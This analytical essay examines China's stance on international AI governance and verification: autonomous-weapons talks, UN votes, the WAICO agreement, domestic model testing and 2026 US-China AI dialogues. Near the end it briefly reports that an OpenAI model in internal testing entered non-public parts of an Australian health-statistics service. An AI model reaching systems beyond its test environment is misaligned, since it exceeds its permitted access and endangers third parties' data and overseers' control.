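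China says an acceptable system always remains under human control, can be suspended by people at any time, and can be used in line with the law of armed conflict. A Harpy that nobody can call back meets neither this definition nor China's definition of an unacceptable system. Many of the weapons that worry other governments also fall between the two classes, and China has not explained which rules would apply to them.

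American policy is also permissive. Since 2012 the Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it lets commanders and officials decide what is appropriate and bans no class of weapon. So neither country has ruled out an autonomous weapon that its armed forces are likely to want.

### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's expert group received a new mandate in 2023. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the group's task, which was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts could list what an agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2025, 42 countries thought the draft was good enough to start negotiations.

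The group finished a year later, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) reports that in October, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to turn the text into a protocol. Elmer Schialer of Peru, the diplomat due to chair the relevant committee, then suggested finishing by 2028.

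The members had to decide at the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The fullest account is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he describes how supporters of the protocol kept weakening their own proposal through the last night to win over Russia and the United States:

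1. On Friday afternoon the text was a mandate to negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed to understand.
2. Later it became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol".
3. At about 2 a.m. the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
4. By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

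Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The experts now have until the end of 2028 to produce a text, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half empty.

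China hardly appears in these accounts. JURIST and Løvold both blame the United States and Russia, and neither reports that China objected to a binding protocol or tried to save the idea, although China had asked for a protocol eight years earlier. Much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, so China may have said more than outsiders know. It may also have been content to let the United States and Russia block the protocol. There is some support for this second possibility in China's 2025 arms control white paper, where China does not call for a treaty in the passage on military AI.

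The wordings that Løvold reports don't mention verification, and there is no public record of China proposing any at the conference. Other states also had good reason to leave it out, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with different software. An inspector could watch an operator approve every strike in a demonstration, and the army could install another program the next day. Counting chips in a data centre is much easier. China's silence on inspections in this field is therefore weaker evidence about an AI treaty than its silence on inspecting launch sites in the space talks.

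States that want a treaty could now negotiate one outside the CCW. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, says some are increasingly prepared to do so if the CCW stays blocked. Governments banned cluster munitions this way in 2008, through talks that began in Oslo. China, Russia and the United States never joined that ban, and they would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too.

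### Three summits on responsible use

Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on the responsible use of military AI, in which China's participation has declined. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a short call to action. The US government also launched its own political declaration there, with more specific promises on legal reviews, testing and the ability to switch systems off, but China did not join it.

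The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "blueprint for action" with more detail on human control and testing. The United States and 60 other countries endorsed it. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the document. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, pointed instead to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that Xi Jinping had announced the previous year.

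The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States did, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, said that weapons should always remain under human control and that countries should give up "the obsession with absolute military advantage". He promised that China would not enter an AI arms race and would keep its policies transparent, and said it would continue bringing AI into its armed forces. He did not explain in his published remarks why China declined to sign.

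The most detailed explanation comes from Jin Liang, a reporter at Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee. Geopolitechs summarises his arguments:

- Phrases such as "responsible use" are vague.
- The declaration does nothing to offset the lead of countries that developed military AI early, so it could entrench Western dominance.
- Some provisions may contain ideological bias.
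- China is catching up quickly and needs freedom to develop and deploy its own systems.
- Military AI involves such sensitive secrets that states would find any international rules extremely difficult to verify or enforce. Each would worry that its rivals might cheat.
- The technology changes much faster than the rules, and the declaration has no real binding force.

Jin thinks the last two reasons also applied to the United States. He is a journalist, not an official, so his list shows which arguments are considered respectable at a party newspaper rather than how the government decided.

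The arguments don't fit together well. A non-binding declaration could hardly take away China's freedom to develop weapons. Vagueness cannot be the whole explanation either, because China endorsed the looser 2023 text and then refused the more precise one in Seoul. The need to catch up is the most convincing reason, and Chinese officials reportedly gave a similar one in private for their caution about cyber law.

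Jin is right that verification is difficult, but in the space talks China treated the same difficulty as a reason to sign a treaty without verification. If China had applied that reasoning to military AI, it would have signed in A Coruña. China seems to give the difficulty of verification more weight when other countries have written the text.

American behaviour changed even more. The United States endorsed both earlier documents under President Joe Biden and rejected the third under President Donald Trump. Jin attributes this to a wish to protect the American lead and to write rules only with allies. The second motive is doubtful, since many of the countries that signed in A Coruña are American allies.

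### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly adopts its non-binding resolutions by majority vote, so no single state can block them and each has to show where it stands. China abstained in the disarmament committee's 2023 vote on the first resolution on autonomous weapons, according to United Nations records. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) reports that it abstained again in 2024. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records the votes of December 2025. In October 2026, 163 countries called for negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

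| Date | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | The Hague call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | Autonomous weapons resolution (committee vote) | Abstained | For |
| September 2024 | Seoul blueprint | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons resolution | Abstained | For |
| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons resolution | Abstained | Against |
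| December 2025 | Resolution on military AI | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| December 2025 | Resolution on AI in nuclear command | Did not oppose | Against |
| February 2026 | A Coruña declaration | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| October 2026 | Call for autonomous weapons negotiations (committee vote) | Did not oppose | Against |

China's preference for the CCW, where it has a veto, is the easiest explanation for its abstentions, but this explanation became weaker in 2025. The 2024 resolution had led to consultations in New York, outside the CCW. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the new resolution ordered no more consultations and only asked the CCW to complete its set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". China still abstained. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations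 of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) shows that China explained its vote, as did Israel, India and several others.

The 2025 resolution on military AI called for much less. It arranged informal exchanges in Geneva, and a delegate who introduced it promised, according to the United Nations transcript, a gradual approach with no "fixed endpoint". It passed by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. China was not among the ten countries that opposed or abstained, so it almost certainly voted in favour. China has been comfortable with open-ended discussion but more hesitant when a text mentions negotiations, even on a subject where it once proposed a protocol.

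By 2025 the United States was opposing texts on which China only abstained, and it opposed the call for talks about military AI that China accepted. China looks like the more cooperative of the two mostly because the government in Washington changed. China's own position has moved little since 2023.

Some people close to these debates now expect more from the United States and China than from the UN. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that Robin Geiss, who heads UNIDIR, said at Tsinghua University in Beijing that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. He suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and hoped that the two countries would take up the issue. At the same event, Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel, said China and the United States should lead the rule-making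 instead of waiting for Europe. The Chinese government, by contrast, insists on broad consensus at the UN.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

China and the United States have agreed on one principle, the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment in 2022, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it in May 2024.

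The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so an AI system could still analyse the radar and satellite data a leader relies on to judge whether an attack is under way. If the analysis is wrong and the leader has only minutes to act, human control may not help much. The two presidents did not define "human control" or set up any way to check compliance, so their statement is at level 0 on the five-level scale, like the 1998 declaration on targeting.

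Compliance would be harder to verify than almost anything else in arms control. An inspector would have to see the software and procedures a government uses to order a nuclear strike, and no nuclear power would show these to a rival. The absence of verification in this case is therefore not evidence about China in particular.

In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. China, the fifth recognised nuclear power, did not, though it may have abstained. Three of the four opponents had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so their votes did not necessarily mean they rejected human control.

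In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2025) of Fudan University in Shanghai suggests how China and the United States could build on the Lima statement. Jiang wants their leaders to reaffirm it and discuss what each side means by human control. The two countries could also promise not to attack AI systems in each other's nuclear command networks, for example by feeding them false data. They could agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, starting in places such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea.

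He also reports that some Chinese experts see China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first as a safeguard against AI errors, because a country that will only retaliate can wait before launching. The argument is sound as long as China's missiles can survive a first strike. It is less reassuring if China prepares to launch them on warning of an attack, as the Pentagon believes it is doing, because its leaders would then face the same time pressure as American leaders.

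Apart from new hotlines and exchanges of safety practices, most of Jiang's proposals are promises that neither side could verify. He acknowledges that they "fall far short of ideal credible and verifiable assurances", but thinks doing nothing would be worse.

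## From the Global AI Governance Initiative to a Shanghai-based AI organisation

China has been more active on civilian AI than on autonomous weapons. Since 2023 it has issued a statement of principles, steered a resolution through the UN General Assembly, published an action plan and founded an international organisation. It has also called several times for AI systems to be tested, but has not said whether foreigners could test Chinese ones.

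### What Xi proposed in 2023

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles, at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing on 18 October 2023. China (2025) submitted it again two years later to a UN commission on science and technology. In the opening lines, China asks states to give development and security equal weight and to reach consensus through dialogue.

The passage on sovereignty is mainly about suppliers. It calls on countries that provide AI products abroad to respect the sovereignty of the countries they supply and obey local law, and it opposes anyone using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. This carries over the promises in the two codes of conduct for cyberspace.

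China then claims an equal right for all countries to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", by which it means sanctions and export controls. The United States had tightened its controls on advanced chips the day before, so the target was obvious. An equal right to develop AI is compatible with a treaty that limits everyone, but China could use it to reject limits that left American companies permanently ahead.

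On safety, China wants AI systems tested and assessed by level of risk, with stricter management for riskier ones. It also wants developers to keep AI under human control and build it so that others can review, monitor and trace it. These provisions are the closest the initiative comes to verification, but China did not define the risk levels or say who would review the systems. Presumably each government would review the companies on its own territory.

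China also supports discussions at the UN about setting up an international institution to govern AI, but it did not say what powers the institution should have. It says that decisions should rest on consensus and that states should proceed gradually.

The initiative proposes no treaty, does not require states to report test results, and sets no consequence for a state that ignores its principles. These gaps are normal for a statement of this kind. Two weeks later, 28 countries including China and the United States agreed on the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which had no enforcement either. It matters more whether China filled these gaps in its later proposals.

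### A UN resolution and an action plan

The first follow-up was a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build up their AI capacity, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 without a vote and with American support. A few months earlier, China had backed an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. Both texts were non-binding and excluded military AI, so each government could support the other's without conceding much.

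The second came a year later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the text, which has 13 points. Most of them concern growth: data centres, clean power, open-source software, shared data sets, and AI in farming, medicine and manufacturing. Three bear on checking:

- Point 8 asks the ITU and two other international standards bodies to speed up technical standards, including standards for safety.
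- Point 10 repeats the call for a risk testing and assessment system. It adds that countries should share information about threats, prepare for emergencies and explore ways to trace AI services.
- Point 12 mentions "mutual recognition platforms for security assessment", as one of several ways in which leading AI countries could help developing ones.

Mutual recognition means that countries accept each other's test results instead of repeating the tests. This saves companies money, but without further safeguards, each country has to trust the other's testing.

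The proposal to share information about threats was new, and it would amount to voluntary reporting, level 1 on the five-level scale. China also supports the open flow of "non-sensitive technical resources", which presumably lets each state decide what is sensitive. Its July 2026 call for global standards for testing large models was the third version of an idea it first put forward in 2023.

### The WAICO agreement

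At the 2025 conference, China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kazakhstan. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, among them Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

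Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. Its main provisions are:

| Subject | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Purposes (Article 2) | Wider access to AI, more cooperation, a non-discriminatory environment, and a collective response to AI risks |
| Scope (Article 3) | Civilian AI only |
| Functions (Article 3) | Matching supply with demand, training, joint research, open-source projects, and coordinating strategies, rules and technical standards |
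| Organs (Article 5) | A Council of the member states, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat |
| Voting (Article 7) | Consensus, or failing that two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must be present |
| Money (Article 9) | Members' contributions, income from projects, and gifts from governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves |
| Membership (Article 10) | Open to every state, with the Council's approval |
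| Entry into force (Article 15) | After three ratifications |
| Withdrawal (Article 17) | At least a year's notice |

China has accepted a voting rule in WAICO that gives it no veto. This is surprising, because it has demanded consensus even for the agenda of an informal UN discussion group on cyber threats. If all 38 founding members ratify, 26 have to attend for a vote to count, and 18 of those 26 could outvote China. China probably sees little danger in this, because it is the host and by far the strongest AI power among the members, and most of the others joined to obtain technology rather than to restrain it.

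A majority would also have very little to impose. Magliveras writes that members have to pay their contributions, but he mentions no duty to report on their AI systems, no testing and no procedure for dealing with a state that breaks the agreement. Xinhua described WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation that would put no "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. WAICO therefore begins at level 0, below the ITU, where states at least have to report on their satellites.

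WAICO could develop further. Its Council may create subsidiary bodies, and the organisation's task of coordinating rules and standards could include common safety tests. Magliveras even thinks that WAICO might one day produce binding principles on AI. That seems optimistic for a body whose founder has promised not to hinder its members, but shared testing standards would be realistic.

The offers China made alongside the signing show what the members expect. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). At a briefing in New York two weeks later, a Zambian diplomat, Moses Jeres, said that computing power was the binding constraint for most African countries. A limit on the largest training runs is a distant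 concern for a government that lacks computing power.

WAICO could not verify a treaty on advanced AI even if it acquired inspectors. China is the only member with leading AI companies, so WAICO could not check whether the United States was complying. It also covers only civilian AI, so a state could keep inspectors out of a data centre by calling it military, even though the same chips can train a commercial model one month and a military one the next.

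Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. Xinhua quoted a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that being the first to ratify showed China's sincerity. The ratification does show that China can move quickly when it wants to, whereas it has left the nuclear test ban treaty unratified for 30 years. But that treaty, unlike WAICO, would let inspectors into China.

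Magliveras points out a risk in the low threshold for entry into force. An organisation with three members could start work with only two present. Both would have to agree to meet the two-thirds requirement, but the organisation would hardly be global. With 38 signatures, the risk is probably small.

### Inside or outside the UN

Xi presented WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and said a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI.

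China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told diplomats at the New York briefing that WAICO would complement the UN, which China considered "the main channel and the main platform" for AI governance. Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, was a little more guarded at the same event. China Daily (2026) reports that he praised the Shanghai conference but said the UN "should remain the inclusive home for AI governance".

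Critics see WAICO as a rival structure. China Economic Review, summarising a report by the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes it as a push to shape technology rules outside the UN system. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, suggests that China has spent years building an alternative to the existing rules. Because most WAICO members have limited technology of their own, SESEC asks whether they will simply adopt standards written in China. Magliveras relays a related suggestion that China will use WAICO's work to influence UN discussions.

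The critics are right that WAICO is legally independent of the UN. It has its own members, budget and council, and the General Assembly did not create it. This is not unusual, since the chemical weapons inspectorate is also independent of the UN. But it is awkward for China, which refused to negotiate on the European Union's space code in 2015 because the EU had no UN mandate. That code, like WAICO, was open to every country. China seems to object to rules made outside the UN mainly when other governments make them.

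There isn't much sign so far that WAICO will weaken the UN. Its declared work is training and technology, for which the UN has little money to offer. In *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), Xiao Qian, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the best case for China's approach. She argues that many developing countries care more about AI in hospitals, schools and farming than about rules for the most advanced models, and that governance should not become a tool of "technological containment". Her first point explains why WAICO attracted members so quickly. The concern about containment could make a treaty harder to agree, because a limit on training AI models can look like containment to the country that is behind.

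### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has two AI bodies of its own, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it may cause. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss AI.

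China supported both bodies, as it had promised in its 2025 action plan. The United States strongly objected when the Assembly approved the panel's members on 12 February 2026 (*UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). On AI governance, China has been more willing than the United States to work through the UN.

But supporting the panel exposes China to little scrutiny. The experts review existing evidence and have no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's records. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) also limits the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. In July 2026 the panel issued a preliminary report on AI's opportunities as well as its risks. Xiao was most struck by the report's argument that the gap between countries increasingly depends on who can shape AI's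 future, not just on who has access to AI.

The Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva that month. China's ambassador there, Jia Guide, asked governments to focus on capacity-building and to keep the UN as the main channel. Xinhua reported that he defined digital sovereignty as the right of countries to choose AI products without pressure and without taking sides. The foreign ministry's definition is broader and also covers each country's path of technological development. Jia's version would be easier to reconcile with a treaty, because a cap on training would still leave countries free to choose whose products they buy.

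On 23 November 2026 Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. China has wanted a UN framework since 2023. Independent oversight is harder for it to accept, and it does not seem to have said publicly whether it would. Its answer will depend on what "independent" means. China's existing position is compatible with a panel of experts that comments on published evidence, but not with a body that could examine Chinese models without the government's permission.

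### Signatures at the summits

China has also taken part in the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, though these are not UN meetings.

| Date | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | Did not sign | Signed |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign |
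| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Signed | Signed |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Did not sign | Did not sign |

None of these texts is binding. The Seoul statement was the most specific of the first four because the governments that signed it agreed to work on thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe. China attended the meeting but did not sign. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined a parallel set of safety commitments there, alongside American and European developers.

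Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk.

China has thus signed the general statements but not joined the two that deal most directly with thresholds and outside tests. That fits its conduct elsewhere, but two cases are weak evidence. China may have disliked the small groups of mostly Western countries that wrote these texts more than their content. Its absence from the Paris Call is even weaker evidence, because only six countries signed and the United States did not.

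### What Chinese regulators already check

At home, China has tested AI services before release for longer than most countries. The main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. They require a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, also reviews the underlying model before the public can use it. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 generative AI services.

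During an inspection, a company must tell the regulator the source, amount and types of its training data, and explain how its staff labelled the data and how its algorithms work. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. An international inspector would want much of the same information.

A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets out the tests. The developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from inciting people to overthrow the state to discrimination and the theft of business secrets. It must put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers have to be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of ordinary questions, a limit that is meant to stop developers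 from passing by making the model refuse everything.

These tests mainly cover what a model outputs. A treaty on advanced AI would focus more on what a model can do, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Chinese experts take such dangers seriously. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's cybersecurity standards committee first published in 2024, has covered more of them over time. The second version, in September 2025, covered the loss of human control and models that spread knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It also proposed grading risks by how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely they use it. A third version followed in September 2026. But the framework is guidance, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it.

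The larger gap is in what companies have to submit, because the 2023 measures apply only to models offered to the public in mainland China. A company could train a very capable model and use it only inside its own laboratory without filing anything under these rules, and so could the army. China's regulators check services at release, but a limit on training would have to be checked before or during the training run.

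### Why foreign inspectors are different

China's AI companies might find international inspections easy to accept, since they already hand over their data and methods to officials. The government would find them harder to accept, even though it inspects the companies this closely.

When the Cyberspace Administration inspects a company, it checks whether the company obeys the state's rules. Under a treaty, foreign inspectors would be checking the state itself. They would want to know whether the Chinese government was hiding a data centre or secretly paying for a forbidden training run, and a Chinese regulator could hardly be expected to accuse its own superiors. International inspections would reduce the government's freedom to use its companies as it likes, whereas domestic inspections increase its power over them.

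The findings would also go to different people. If a Chinese official discovers a dangerous model, the government can order changes and tell nobody, but if a foreigner does, China may face a public accusation, sanctions or a rival that has learned how the model works. The Data Security Law of 2021 reflects this concern by barring anyone from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. China could create an exception for treaty inspectors, as it has for the chemical weapons inspectorate, but its top leaders would have to approve it.

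None of this is unique to China. American companies have let government testers examine some of their models, but the United States has not offered Chinese officials the same access.

Domestic testing could still be useful to an international system, because inspectors rarely start from nothing. In countries without nuclear weapons, for example, the national authorities keep the accounts of nuclear material that the IAEA checks. An AI agreement could divide the work in a similar way:

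1. Governments agree on common tests for a few dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.
2. Each regulator tests its own country's models and reports the results.
3. Foreign experts repeat a random selection of the tests, over a remote connection that lets them question the model but not copy it.
4. If the results differ by more than an agreed margin, the experts may ask for an explanation or a supervised test on site.

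The first two steps would be level 1, and China could take them with its existing institutions. The third would require consent to foreign testing but no visit to a data centre. A supervised test would be at least level 3.

Drug regulation offers another precedent, close to the mutual recognition in China's 2025 plan. The United States and the EU began accepting each other's inspections of drug factories only after each had examined whether the other's inspectorates were competent. Foreign experts could similarly examine how a Chinese regulator tests AI models without examining every model themselves. That would protect more commercial secrets, but it would work badly if the regulator wanted to deceive them.

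Outsiders can already test some Chinese models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies publish the weights of many of their models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so anyone with enough chips can run and test them. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, which it could do without China's permission only because the company had released them. But the models that matter most to a treaty may be ones that developers keep to themselves, and a foreign tester would need the consent of both the company and the Chinese government to test those.

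## The AI talks with Washington and the calls for a slowdown in 2026

The United States has the strongest reason to want access to unreleased Chinese models, and China has the same interest in American ones. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no further official talks on AI before President Joe Biden left office, although he and Xi Jinping made their promise about human control of nuclear weapons that November.

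Under President Donald Trump, the AI talks grew out of trade talks. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to set up a trade council, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). By September, their trade negotiators were also discussing AI. That month, the head of a leading American AI company proposed slowing AI down, and China had to respond.

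### A slowdown joined to chip controls

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the AI industry had to slow itself down. He also wanted the US government to keep advanced AI chips and chip-making machinery out of China, and to act against smugglers and the remote use of data centres outside China (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

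From an American point of view, the two requests fit together. If American companies slow down while Chinese companies keep going, the Americans lose their lead. Chip controls would slow the Chinese companies too, without negotiations with China or inspections of its data centres. But because the controls would slow China whether or not it agreed, the plan gave it nothing in return for cooperating.

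China's commerce ministry replied within two days, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan remarks that the ministry treated an executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy. The state newspaper Global Times interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, pointed out that Amodei was openly trying to widen the American lead even though he accepted that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, argued that once people think AI will decide national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

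Xiao is right that Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips. That is a reason to examine Anthropic's argument carefully, but it doesn't make it wrong. Xiang's objection is more serious, because a country is unlikely to cooperate on a slowdown with a rival that is trying to increase its lead.

The foreign ministry was milder. On 15 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about the American calls for a slowdown. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said the speed of AI development made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He pointed to China's new safety framework, published the day before, and said no single country or company could find effective solutions on its own. The ministry also said spreading a narrative of AI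 as a threat served nobody's interests, according to a headline on the Chuzhou city news site.

Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. He shifted the discussion to the UN and "broad-based consensus", which is how China usually wants to discuss new rules. The commerce ministry was angry about chips. The September replies therefore show clearly that China rejects a slowdown tied to export controls, but much less about how it would answer a proposal for equal limits on both countries.

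### An AI dialogue inside the trade talks

A few days later, American and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI at their eighth round of consultations, held in the United States. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. The commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

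The advantage of this arrangement is that the trade negotiators meet often and have their leaders' attention, which the Geneva talks did not keep. But trade officials are used to exchanging concessions, so either side may be tempted to offer cooperation on safety in return for chips or lower tariffs. A trade dispute could also stop the AI talks, as may have happened to the meetings on hacking after 2017.

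Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th Trump said he did not expect any moves towards guardrails on AI. He wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). At the White House the same day, Xi urged safeguards and said AI should stay under human control (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). Trump's remark therefore misdescribed Xi's public position, but it may have been more accurate about limits on development, since there is no public sign that Xi proposed any.

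The summit's results came out on 26 September. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the "next round" in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called China's one-page statement "light on details" and said the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though some analysts thought the working-level contacts were important.

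Two days later, a foreign journalist asked Guo whether China was changing its position. The journalist said China had always wanted comprehensive rules that many countries helped to write, while the new arrangement looked more like the American preference for narrow safety talks and alerts between particular countries. The Russian news agency Sputnik carried the question at length. Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel. He added that talking to the United States was also "an important pathway" for AI governance, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

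The journalist had a point, but the two positions can be reconciled, because an alert channel between two countries sets no rules for other countries. China insisted on a UN mandate for the European Union's space code in 2015, but the agreement shows that it does not insist on one for practical cooperation with the United States.

### What an alert would involve

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave the fullest American account of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two countries would also share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, and use a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

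A week later, the two governments still hadn't said who would staff the channel, what kind of incident would trigger an alert, or how each side should respond to one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also reported that China's public summary did not mention Bessent's plan to discuss testing before release.

A recent case shows why the threshold matters. OpenAI has said that in June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Because the harm was apparently small and the system belonged to a third country, the US government could reasonably decide that the incident did not concern China. But a Chinese official might think that any model that leaves its test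 environment should trigger an alert, since the next one might enter a Chinese network.

The channel is at level 1 on the five-level scale, voluntary reporting. Each government decides what to tell the other, and neither can inspect the model, the laboratory or the records behind an alert, or tell whether silence means nothing has happened. The channel may still be useful in a crisis. If a Chinese model attacked an American power company by accident, a quick message from Beijing could keep American officials from treating the attack as an act of war. They would have to decide whether to believe the message, and would probably check it against their own intelligence.

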